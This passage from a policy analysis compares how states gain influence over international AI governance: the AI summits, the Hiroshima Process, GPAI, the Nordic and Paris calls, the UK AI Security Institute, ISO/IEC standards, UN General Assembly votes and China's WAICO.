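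France invited many more participants to its February 2025 "Action Summit", which drew people from more than 100 countries according to the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025). Early counts of the countries that signed the declaration ranged from 58 in The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) to 61 in Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. US Vice-President J. D. Vance told the summit that regulation could hold back AI, and the United States did not sign. Britain also refused, but because its government thought the text contained too little on global governance and national security.

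Britain founded the AI summits but would not sign the main text of the one held fifteen months later. The founder of a summit series that changes hosts has no special rights over it, because each host sets its own agenda.

| Summit | Main text | Who signed | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No major AI power |
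| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers' statement | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States | China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies at first, later 20 | Most Chinese developers |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China and India | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 88 countries and international organisations at first, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom | No major AI power |

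India brought the United States back with a voluntary text about access to AI, economic growth and development, which corresponds to a text near 2 in the example above. American officials signed it while telling the same summit that they rejected global governance of AI. India gained wider support than any previous summit host, and the attention of many governments that the Bletchley summit had left out, but almost no government had to change its plans.

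The Netherlands and South Korea have run a parallel series of summits on military AI, known as REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action at the first summit in The Hague in February 2023. A similar number backed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not. More specific wording may have lost the organisers some support. But relations between Washington and its allies had also worsened by then, so the wording cannot explain the whole decline.

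### Japan and the Hiroshima Process

Japan put less effort into ceremony and more into follow-up. Five months after the Hiroshima summit of May 2023, the G7 leaders agreed on eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In 2024 Japan set up a friends group for governments outside the G7 that supported the principles, and more than 50 countries and regions have joined. The OECD, which had the staff to do so, then turned the code into a questionnaire.

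Developers can volunteer to answer questions on subjects such as how they identify risks, protect their models from theft and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round in 2025, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Japanese companies such as NEC and Fujitsu. Customers and officials can now compare the companies' answers, but nobody audits them, and a company that stops reporting faces no penalty. The largest developers had also already published much of the information elsewhere.

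Other governments still build on the process. France and Japan reaffirmed it in April 2026, when Macron also welcomed Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's wish to hold an AI summit in Japan, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Japan has done well on the first two tests of influence, since its text survived and others joined. There is less evidence that companies changed what they do.

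### The Global Partnership on AI

Canada and France had tried to create a lasting institution earlier. In 2018, when Canada chaired the G7, they proposed an international expert panel on AI, partly inspired by the UN's climate panel. The United States resisted at first because it feared the panel would lead to burdensome regulation. It joined in 2020, after American officials came to see the project as a way for democracies to counter China. The project launched that June as the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, with fifteen founding members, including the EU.

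The Global Partnership on AI had a council of governments, a secretariat at the OECD, and expert working groups on responsible AI, data governance, innovation and the future of work. Canada and France each hosted a centre that supported the experts. Membership grew to 29, but the partnership had no clear way to turn the experts' projects into government decisions. When governments urgently wanted advice on advanced AI after the release of ChatGPT, they mostly went to the G7, the OECD and the new British summit instead.

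In July 2024 the members merged the partnership with the OECD's work on AI, forming a body of 44 members that kept the partnership's name. Canada and France had helped create a group that outlived several changes of government, and Montreal and Paris gained a role in international research, but the two countries lost most of their control over the group. Japan avoided losing control by giving its follow-up work to the OECD from the start, although that meant it never had an institution of its own.

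### The Norwegian and Finnish call

Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, launched their appeal on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. Støre said that warnings from people in AI companies had prompted the appeal, and he compared the institution he wanted with the International Atomic Energy Agency (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). The two leaders make three demands in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026).

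1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

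Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing twenty countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, said that AI's risks cross borders, so safeguards require cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing. India and South Korea were also missing, so none of the four countries that had hosted an AI summit signed at the launch. These hosts may have preferred their own initiatives.

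The signatories asked for more than any summit had, but their demands are vague on the most important points. They directed their call for mandatory testing at companies, although only a government can make it mandatory. They named no capability thresholds and asked UN members only to "explore" an institution. The demands would also require little of most signatories, because few of them have companies that would need to test a frontier model before release. The limits would fall mainly on American and Chinese developers. This makes the signatures weaker evidence of commitment, though it doesn't make the demands wrong.

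Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that governments would spend years negotiating a worldwide agreement while the companies carried on. He told reporters that the EU and the United States could already enforce existing laws, including those against computer attacks, and threaten executives with prison, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. That would be faster, but Norway and Finland have no comparable authority over the developers, so most of what they can do is persuade others.

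Their appeal did lead to further work. Leaders from 31 countries joined an online meeting on 28 October, according to Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026). Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*, citing the Norwegian government, reports that experts from interested states will now discuss possible international mechanisms. Romania, which had not signed at the launch, took part in the meeting and offered its expertise. Norway also plans to follow up the call in 2027, when it chairs digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). That gives the initiative a forum for a year, though only among a small group of countries.

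### From the Nordic call to the Paris Call

On 9 November Macron convened about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, and announced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it, and all but France had signed the Nordic appeal. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

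The companies promised to publish what they know about their models' capabilities and risks, make it easier for qualified outsiders to evaluate them, and build in ways to shut them down. All the signatories agreed to put non-sensitive results in a public repository and to consider a new mechanism for international cooperation, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). These promises resemble what the leaders of Norway and Finland had requested, but they are voluntary, and the leaders had asked for mandatory testing.

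It is hard to say how much credit Norway and Finland deserve. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists their appeal among the efforts it builds on, along with the Hiroshima Process, the Seoul commitments, the G7 meeting at Evian and the Security Council's debate. But WGAU's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) reported that Macron had already urged the G7 countries in June to cooperate on regulating advanced AI, and he would probably have held a similar meeting without their appeal. The appeal may have affected what he asked companies to promise, and it showed him which governments were likely to sign.

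Takaichi and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, joined the meeting, but neither Britain nor Japan is among the six signatories. Takaichi said states could take different approaches to overseeing models. Burnham offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

### Britain's access to unreleased models

Few governments could have made Burnham's offer. Britain set up a £100 million task force on frontier AI in 2023 and used it to form the AI Safety Institute, which it launched at Bletchley. Chambers reported in the trade magazine Technology Record that Japan, Canada, OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the institute from the beginning. The institute recruited researchers from the leading developers and universities and paid them far more than most civil servants.

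Developers were slow to give the institute access to their models. In the spring of 2024, press reports suggested that most had not yet let it test models before release. By the end of that year, it had worked with its American counterpart to test both a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Its first report on trends, in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models.

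This access lets British officials learn what a new model can do before most other governments do, which matters for defending banks and hospitals against cyberattacks. The institute's researchers also look for ways around a model's safeguards and report them to the developer. Both OpenAI and Anthropic said in 2025 that they had strengthened safeguards as a result. Britain can therefore affect models used in other countries without a treaty, as long as the developer wants the help.

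Other governments may also learn from the institute. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), British and Norwegian ministers committed in November 2026 to explore several areas of cooperation, including one in which the institute and AI Norway, the Norwegian government's AI body, would share best practice on testing. The statement creates no legal obligations. If the plan goes ahead, Norway could get knowledge it would take years to build alone, and Britain could get a partner more likely to use British methods.

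The institute has no legal right to this access. A developer can give it less time or a limited version of a model, and the institute cannot delay a release. The American government could also restrict what companies share with foreigners, as it did with Anthropic's customers in June. The EU's AI Office has legal powers that Britain lacks but less experience of testing frontier models. British ministers have talked for years about a law on frontier AI without passing one. In autumn 2026 they were considering whether to require companies to report serious incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). The paper also argues that Britain should use its expertise to coordinate middle powers, but Britain has not yet turned that expertise into an international rule.

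### The International AI Safety Report

Britain also commissioned the International AI Safety Report at Bletchley and provides its secretariat. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and about 100 experts contribute to each edition. Around 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD have nominated people to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the chair and writers decide what to publish. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line. The AI report's writers can therefore work faster and more freely, but no government has to endorse their findings.

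The International AI Safety Report came out in an interim version before the Seoul summit, in full in January 2025 and in a second edition in February 2026. It notes where researchers disagree and makes no policy recommendations, so negotiators can use it as a common reference without first accepting anyone's proposal. The United States backed the first edition but not the second, though American researchers still contributed to it.

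The report's ideas also spread through the people who write it. Bengio chaired the group that drafted the sections on reducing technical risks in the EU's code of practice, and he now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel. LawZero, the research organisation he founded, supported the Paris Call. Britain paid for much of the work that gave these ideas official standing, but the ideas were not British government policy, and Bengio would have been an influential scientist without the report. A country that supplies expertise often can't choose what the experts conclude or which government listens to them.

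### A network under a new name

Several countries created institutes like Britain's after Bletchley. In November 2024 ten members (Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States) held the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, with the United States as chair. The members jointly tested the same models and compared results. Singapore led much of the work on languages other than English, which American and British testers had largely overlooked and in which safeguards are often weaker.

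The American government then changed its priorities. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December the network's members also dropped "safety" from its name, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator.

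The network's new name describes a narrower job. Its members work on how to measure what a model can do, and leave each government to decide what is too dangerous. This probably helped keep the United States involved while it was rejecting international rules elsewhere. The signatories of the Paris Call now want to build their common evaluation framework on the network's work, so its methods could influence rules that the network would never have proposed. China is not a member, but it has had a comparable association of research bodies since 2025.

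### Who wins in standards committees

Expertise also gives a country influence in the committees that write technical standards, but only if the country can organise its experts. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) each have one member per country, usually the national standards institute. Experts write a draft in a working group, then national members comment and vote on it. A draft normally passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Most of the content is settled by the voting stage, so a company that first hears of a standard then has little chance of changing it.

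The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli found in *The New Global Rulers* (2011) that a country's influence over international standards depends on how well its own standards system fits the international one, as well as on its market size and technology. In Germany, a single national institute, DIN, gathers companies' views early and takes an agreed position to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In the United States, hundreds of private organisations write competing standards, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the country's ISO member, coordinates them only loosely. In Büthe and Mattli's surveys of companies, European firms tended to hear about proposals sooner and influence them more, while American firms more often had to adapt their products afterwards.

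They compared this with international accounting standards, where the positions were reversed. The United States had one powerful national standard-setter, European countries had weaker and more varied systems, and the Americans did better. Since the American market was very large in both fields, market power alone cannot explain the difference.

ISO and IEC set up a joint committee on AI, called SC 42, in 2017, and its record only partly fits Büthe and Mattli's theory. An Irish expert led its working group on trustworthiness and a Japanese expert led the one on uses of AI, so countries without frontier developers have held important positions. The committee's first chair worked for Huawei, and Büthe and Mattli would expect China's centrally organised standards system to do well. But the American body ANSI runs the committee's secretariat, even though the American system is loosely organised.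 The American government may have partly compensated for this through its own standards agency, NIST, which published a widely used framework for managing AI risk in 2023. Nobody can say which countries have shaped SC 42's standards most without a count of whose proposals survived in its drafts.

Europe's experience is another reason for caution. SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), describes how an organisation should manage AI, for instance by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and auditing itself. Researchers at the European Commission concluded that international standards of this kind were not enough for the AI Act, because they focus more on an organisation's own objectives than on harm to people's health, safety and rights. European committees are therefore writing separate standards, which are years late. If European countries had dominated SC 42, they might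 have needed fewer separate standards, though much of the international drafting came before the Act was final.

Companies have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 without any law requiring it. Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have all obtained certificates for at least some of their services, largely because business customers ask for them. The auditor checks that the company follows its management procedures but does not assess whether a model is safe to release.

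### Which commitments changed practice

Critics say that AI summits produce little besides declarations. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said he had nothing against the content of the Paris Call, but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work" (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). His criticism is fair for most of the texts that governments have signed, but less fair for some of the promises that companies made.

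| Commitment | Who made it | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Let governments test models before release (Bletchley, 2023) | Leading developers and a small group of governments | Britain and the United States test some models, with the developers' consent |
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul, 2024) | 16 companies, later 20 | Most of the largest developers published one; several others missed the deadline |
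| Answer the OECD's questions (Hiroshima Process, 2025) | Developers that volunteer | 20 organisations answered in the first round, without an audit |
| Promote open, inclusive and ethical AI (Paris, 2025) | About 60 countries | No clear change in what companies do |
| Explore an international institution (Nordic call, 2026) | 20 countries and the European Commission | Leaders have met once and experts will study options |

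The Seoul commitments are the best evidence that a summit can change what companies do. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published safety frameworks in 2023, so the summit did not change much for them. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first ones in February 2025, within about a week of the commitments' deadline. The deadline is the most plausible reason that three competitors did this at the same time.

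A weakness of the frameworks is that each company sets its own limits and can rewrite them. Companies also interpret their promises loosely. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until weeks later. Sixty British members of parliament accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, but they could do no more than write an open letter.

California has since made these promises binding with Senate Bill 53, and the EU's code of practice also expects a safety framework. By then most of the companies had written one, which made it harder for them to argue that the requirement was impossible. The summit, unlike California and the EU, could not enforce such a rule.

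In Seoul, named companies promised a specific document by a set date, and anyone could check whether it existed. The governments that signed the Paris statement in 2025 promised nothing an outsider could check. The Paris Call of 2026 falls between the two. It has named companies and a planned public repository for test results, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, and Libnanews found no timetable in the French announcement. If the repository opens, outsiders will at least see which of the ten companies have added results.

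## How much influence comes from votes and members?

Every member of the UN has one vote in the General Assembly, so Tuvalu's vote counts as much as that of the United States. A government that has no AI companies and controls no chokepoint can still affect the outcome if enough others vote with it. Larger countries want small states' votes because a sponsor that wins over many of them can claim to speak for most of the world.

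### The 118 states outside

*Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, counted how many states took part in seven prominent initiatives outside the UN: the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention, and declarations from the Global Partnership on AI, the G7 and the summits at Bletchley and Seoul. The G7 countries had taken part in all seven, while 118 other states, mostly in the developing world, had taken part in none.

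Those 118 countries are 61% of the UN's members, but they were not excluded from every international effort on AI. The count excludes UN bodies such as UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, whose 193 members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. It also ends with the Seoul summit of May 2024. Many more governments signed the New Delhi Declaration in 2026, so a new count would probably be lower.

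States' participation in AI governance is still very uneven. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that only a few states take part continuously in the most important collaborations, although governments, companies and international organisations have adopted hundreds of guides and frameworks. He also cites a 2023 survey that found 47 proposals for global AI institutions.

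A country can gain influence by offering seats in a new forum to countries that existing ones leave out. France already belongs to the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership, so it gains little from one more meeting. A country that belongs to none of them may get its first chance to object to a text before it is final, and perhaps some training for its officials. It also has few earlier commitments that a new one could contradict.

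Using a seat also takes staff and money. A small foreign ministry may have one official for all digital policy, and it pays for flights to Geneva from the same budget as everything else. A sponsor that pays for travel and training therefore offers more than a sponsor that only sends an invitation.

### Consensus in 2024 and 2025

In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, its first resolution devoted to AI. The United States led work on the text, which promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, and more than 120 other states co-sponsored or backed it, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). China's July resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity had the support of about 140 states, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, and it also passed without a vote.

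Natorski's account of how diplomats write about AI helps explain why this was so easy. Their texts typically pair opportunities with risks and treat the technology as inevitable, so governments that want faster development and those that want more caution can both find sentences to support. It also helped that Washington and Beijing asked for different things.

The next resolution created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue, as the Global Digital Compact had planned. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, and the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) lists the Assembly's president as the draft's sponsor. No major AI power could claim the text as its own, which probably made it easier for the others to accept.

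On 26 August 2025, the Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, as Spain's foreign ministry's *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025) reported. It set up two bodies:

- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the technology's risks, opportunities and effects.
- The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together to discuss policy. The UN scheduled its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027, with the panel presenting a report at each.

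To reach consensus, the negotiators gave up most of the provisions that would have turned discussion into rules. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, an early draft provided for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance. This proved contentious, and the next draft replaced it with negotiations on a declaration of "common understandings". In the final version, the results only feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact and further discussions. The Secretary-General must also support the panel and the dialogue from existing resources.

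The developing countries gave some ground here. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, said the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" in the talks, according to the UN's meeting record. He added that it had not given up its priorities, which included help with building capacity and a real part in AI governance.

The United States could have asked for a vote on the AI resolution but let it pass. At the same meeting, it was willing to cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics.

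### The vote on the panel's members

In February 2026 the Secretary-General proposed 40 names for the UN's artificial intelligence panel, and the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the UN's record. The United States and Paraguay voted against. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called for a vote.

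Lauren Lovelace of the American mission called the UN's scientific panel on AI "a significant overreach" and said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". Washington could not persuade its closest partners to oppose the panel. Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* notes that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China. The vote took place four months before the dispute over access to Anthropic's models.

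Two American professors and two Chinese experts serve on the UN's 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence. Ukraine abstained from the vote to approve the panel because it objected to a Russian member, according to Lederer in *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

The margin makes the membership look more engaged than it was. Only 121 states took part, while the other 72, more than a third of the members, neither voted nor abstained. Some missions may have had nobody in the room.

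### The Russian draft of November 2026

Russia introduced a draft in the Second Committee, which deals with economic questions and includes all UN members. According to its title, the draft supports the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. The 13-point text affirms the UN's role in discussing AI, calls for wider access for developing countries and opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few states and companies. It does not cover military uses, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026).

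The committee approved the draft in late November by 79 votes to 57. Reports differ on the number of abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47, citing the UN's press release, while Sputnik and other Russian outlets give 42. The UN's figure is more plausible because it brings the total to 183 states, the same number that voted on a text about sand and dust storms that the committee approved alongside the draft.

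| Text | Who put it forward | Result | Who voted against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | United States, with over 120 backers | No vote | Nobody |
| AI capacity-building, July 2024 | China, with about 140 backers | No vote | Nobody |
| Scientific panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | President of the General Assembly | No vote | Nobody |
| Appointment of the panel, February 2026 | Secretary-General | 117–2, 2 abstentions | Paraguay, United States |
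| Support for the panel and Dialogue, November 2026 (committee stage) | Russia and four co-sponsors | 79–57, 47 abstentions | United States, United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Norway and others |

Abstentions do not count as votes under the Assembly's rules, so a draft like Russia's needs only more supporters than opponents. Russia's draft won 58% of the votes cast, but its 79 supporters were only 41% of the UN's 193 members. Most delegations opposed the draft, abstained or did not vote, although Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, claimed that most had rejected Western arguments for delay.

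The 134 members of the Group of 77 could easily have carried the vote by themselves, but at least 55 of them did not support the draft. Paraguay opposed it, and Zambia abstained because developing countries had no secured funding to take part in the second Global Dialogue. Mexico voted in favour, but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue.

Few of the opponents argued against sharing AI with poorer countries. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence another UN process before the real discussions had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said their objections were mainly procedural. Russia replied that the draft did not duplicate anything.

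These procedural arguments may have been sincere, since the 2025 negotiators had deliberately left the next steps open. Russia's standing probably also mattered. Many governments have been reluctant to give it a diplomatic success since it invaded Ukraine, and having North Korea as a co-sponsor was unlikely to win over doubters. The same committee approved a text on trade and development by 134 votes to 3, so its members do not always split this way. A similar text on AI from Brazil or Kenya might have done much better, though nobody has tried it.

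The full General Assembly is due to consider the draft in December 2026. The same states vote there, so it will probably pass unless some of the abstainers oppose it.

### Votes and capabilities

The states that opposed the Russian draft include most of those that could put an AI rule into practice. Of the two countries that build most frontier models, the United States opposed it and China supported it. The Netherlands and Japan, which make most of the world's advanced chipmaking equipment, also opposed it, the Netherlands as an EU member.

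Epoch AI estimates that 72% of recently added AI computing power is in the United States. The 79 supporters together have much less than the remaining 28%, since Europe and Japan have some of it. An agreement to limit the training of dangerous models would cover 28% of this computing power if every state except the United States joined, and about 82% if only the United States and China did.

This comparison is fair for rules about training, but less so for rules about use. Each government has authority over its own hospitals, schools and welfare offices. The 79 states that supported the Russian draft included China and India, which together have more than a third of the world's people. An agreement among those 79 states on how public bodies use AI would affect a large part of humanity, regardless of who trained the models.

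The vote also didn't reliably show which side a country was on. TASS named Brazil, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar among the supporters, but India had signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration earlier the same month, and Qatar belongs to Pax Silica. Neither apparently saw a conflict, and neither risked much by voting for the resolution. It requires nothing specific of its supporters, so a government can vote for it to please one partner and still sign agreements with another.

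### What a majority can decide

General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, except when they concern the running of the UN itself. There, the Assembly has the authority to create bodies, appoint people to them and set their budgets. For example, the United States voted against the appointments to the scientific panel, but the members took their seats and will keep them until February 2029.

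A panel that every region helped to choose could have a good deal of influence. It can tell a minister in Lagos or Jakarta what researchers know about AI without seeming to speak for the companies that sell it. Its assessments could also affect which risks appear in later texts. Young would call this intellectual leadership, exercised here by a body that no single state controls.

The majority has less power over money. The United States owes 22% of the UN's regular budget, the largest share of any member, and the other members cannot make it pay on time. Because the panel and the Dialogue must rely on existing resources, a shortfall would affect them quickly. Zambia's abstention shows that money already limits who can attend.

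The votes on military AI show that a large majority can still leave out the states whose conduct it most wants to change. In November 2024 a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a text from the Netherlands and South Korea by 165 votes to 2, with only Russia and North Korea against, according to the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States voted for the text, which mostly asked states to share knowledge and submit their views. A year later it voted against a similar resolution, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that American diplomats said the later resolution could lead towards centralised global control of a critical technology.

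In the same session, 118 states backed a resolution on the risks of using AI in the command systems of nuclear weapons, and nine opposed it. The nine included the United States, Russia, France and North Korea, which have nuclear weapons, and Israel, which almost certainly does, according to the UN's record and the Arms Control Association. States without such weapons could support the text without giving anything up. The majority that adopted rules for mining the deep seabed in 1982 had a similar weakness, because the United States opposed them.

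Russia's record on these votes also makes its own draft less convincing. In November, Russia presented itself as a champion of shared rules, but only for civilian AI, and its ambassador has said he sees no reason for further limits on military AI. A sponsor has not accepted limits on itself if its resolution excludes its most sensitive activities.

### How WAICO works

China has gone beyond resolutions and founded an organisation, WAICO, which is open to all states. The columnist Anna Sytnik has examined its founding agreement, which the Russian foreign ministry published. She sits on an expert council that advises on Russia's role in BRICS, the group of large emerging economies, so she has no obvious reason to disparage WAICO.

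According to Sytnik, the agreement creates two permanent organs, a council and a secretariat. Every member has one vote in the council. The members try to reach consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority if they fail. With 38 members voting, that would take 26 votes, so any 13 members could block a decision. China has no veto, and its single vote would be less than 3% of the total.

Formally, this is more equal than the UN Security Council, where China and four other states have a veto. But before members vote, somebody has to choose the subject, write the draft and find the money. Sytnik warns that equal votes do not guarantee an equal part in this work.

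| Feature | What the agreement provides | Who it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | One per member, by consensus or two-thirds | Small states |
| Seat | Shanghai | China, as host of the secretariat |
| Depositary, which keeps the treaty and records who has joined | Chinese government | China slightly, as the work is mostly clerical |
| Choice of chair and staff | Members must consider regional balance, but with no fixed rotation | Whoever organises support best |
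| Funding | Annual dues, voluntary gifts and income from joint projects | Large donors |
| Scope | Civilian AI only | States with military AI programmes |
| Disputes | Consultation, without compulsory arbitration | States that can afford to wait |

Funding is the weakest part of the design. States, companies and individuals may give money if the council approves. The agreement does not limit how much can come from one donor, require a public register of gifts, or set up a procedure for conflicts of interest. China, or a Chinese company seeking customers among the members, could therefore pay for most of the organisation's work without breaking any rule.

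WAICO also has no permanent body of independent scientists, although its members intend to coordinate rules and technical standards. The secretariat will need technical advice, and much of it will probably come from Chinese experts unless the council deliberately looks elsewhere, because China has more AI experts than all the other members combined.

### From 29 signatories to 38

*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that no other country had formally announced it would join WAICO before the signing ceremony on 16 July 2026. The 29 signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian states. António Guterres attended the ceremony, which gave the organisation some of the UN's standing without making it part of the UN.

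By 12 August, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, was speaking of 38 founding states. Bangladesh chose to be an observer.

Signing a treaty mostly states an intention, and a government usually has to ratify it before it has duties under it. Many signatories had not finished ratifying the agreement when Sytnik wrote. Клерк.ру reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026 and gives the same date for the Russian decree that accepted it. That date may therefore be when Russia became bound by the agreement, not when the organisation began.

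The number of states that ratify matters more for the council than the number that signed. If only 20 states had joined by its first meeting, 14 votes would be enough to override an objection and 7 to block a proposal. Early members would also choose the first chair and approve the first budget, and states that joined later would have to accept those decisions. Gruber's theory of go-it-alone power describes this kind of pressure to join, but the pressure works only if staying out harms a country. So far, a country that stays out of WAICO loses little besides the offer of help.

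WAICO's offer of a seat has so far attracted only some of the countries that earlier initiatives left out. Five of its 38 founders (Brazil, China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa) belong to the G20 and so had already endorsed the G20's AI principles. At most 33 founders could therefore be among the 118 states that the UN's advisers counted as left out, so at least 85 of those states have not signed.

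BRICS was also divided. Seven of its eleven members signed, but India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did not. When BRICS leaders met in Delhi in September 2026, they welcomed China's AI conference in Shanghai in their declaration but did not mention WAICO, which was founded on the eve of the conference. India wants to speak for developing countries itself, and Sytnik thinks it might join if WAICO gave its members real influence over decisions. Egypt and India both voted for the Russian draft two months later, which shows that it is easier to get a country's vote than to persuade it to join an organisation.

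### Access or influence

China says WAICO exists to share the benefits of AI more equally. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent body that will uphold the UN Charter and promote AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. At the conference that followed the signing, Xi Jinping called for a "just and equitable" global governance system and warned against stretching the idea of national security too far, a reference to American export controls.

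China has backed this with specific offers. It promised developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes, AI application centres run jointly with regional organisations, and a weather-warning system called MAZU for 30 countries. A country that floods every year can use such a system whatever China's motives are. Sytnik points out that the UN can give 193 states a place to agree on principles, but it has no chips, cloud services or model licences to hand out.

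Critics see WAICO as a vehicle for Chinese influence. No G7 or EU member has joined, so it lacks all seven countries that took part in every initiative the UN advisers counted. This limits what WAICO can do about frontier models, because China is the only member with leading developers. Sytnik's description of the agreement includes no requirement that those developers change a model or admit an inspector.

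The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that the organisation can shape how countries use AI without any formal authority, so it shouldn't be dismissed as just for show, as some in the West have done. Sytnik describes how this could happen. China already proposes standards, signs agreements to recognise them and writes its national requirements into contracts and aid programmes. An official who has trained on a Chinese system, and whose ministry runs one, will find Chinese technical requirements the natural choice when the country writes its own requirements.

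WAICO's numbers may count most in standards committees, where each country also has one vote. If several dozen WAICO members took part in SC 42, the international committee on AI standards, and voted together, they could block a Western proposal or help pass a Chinese one. But they would first have to become participating members and find experts to follow the work, which few of them can do today. WAICO's training programmes could enable more of them to do so in a few years.

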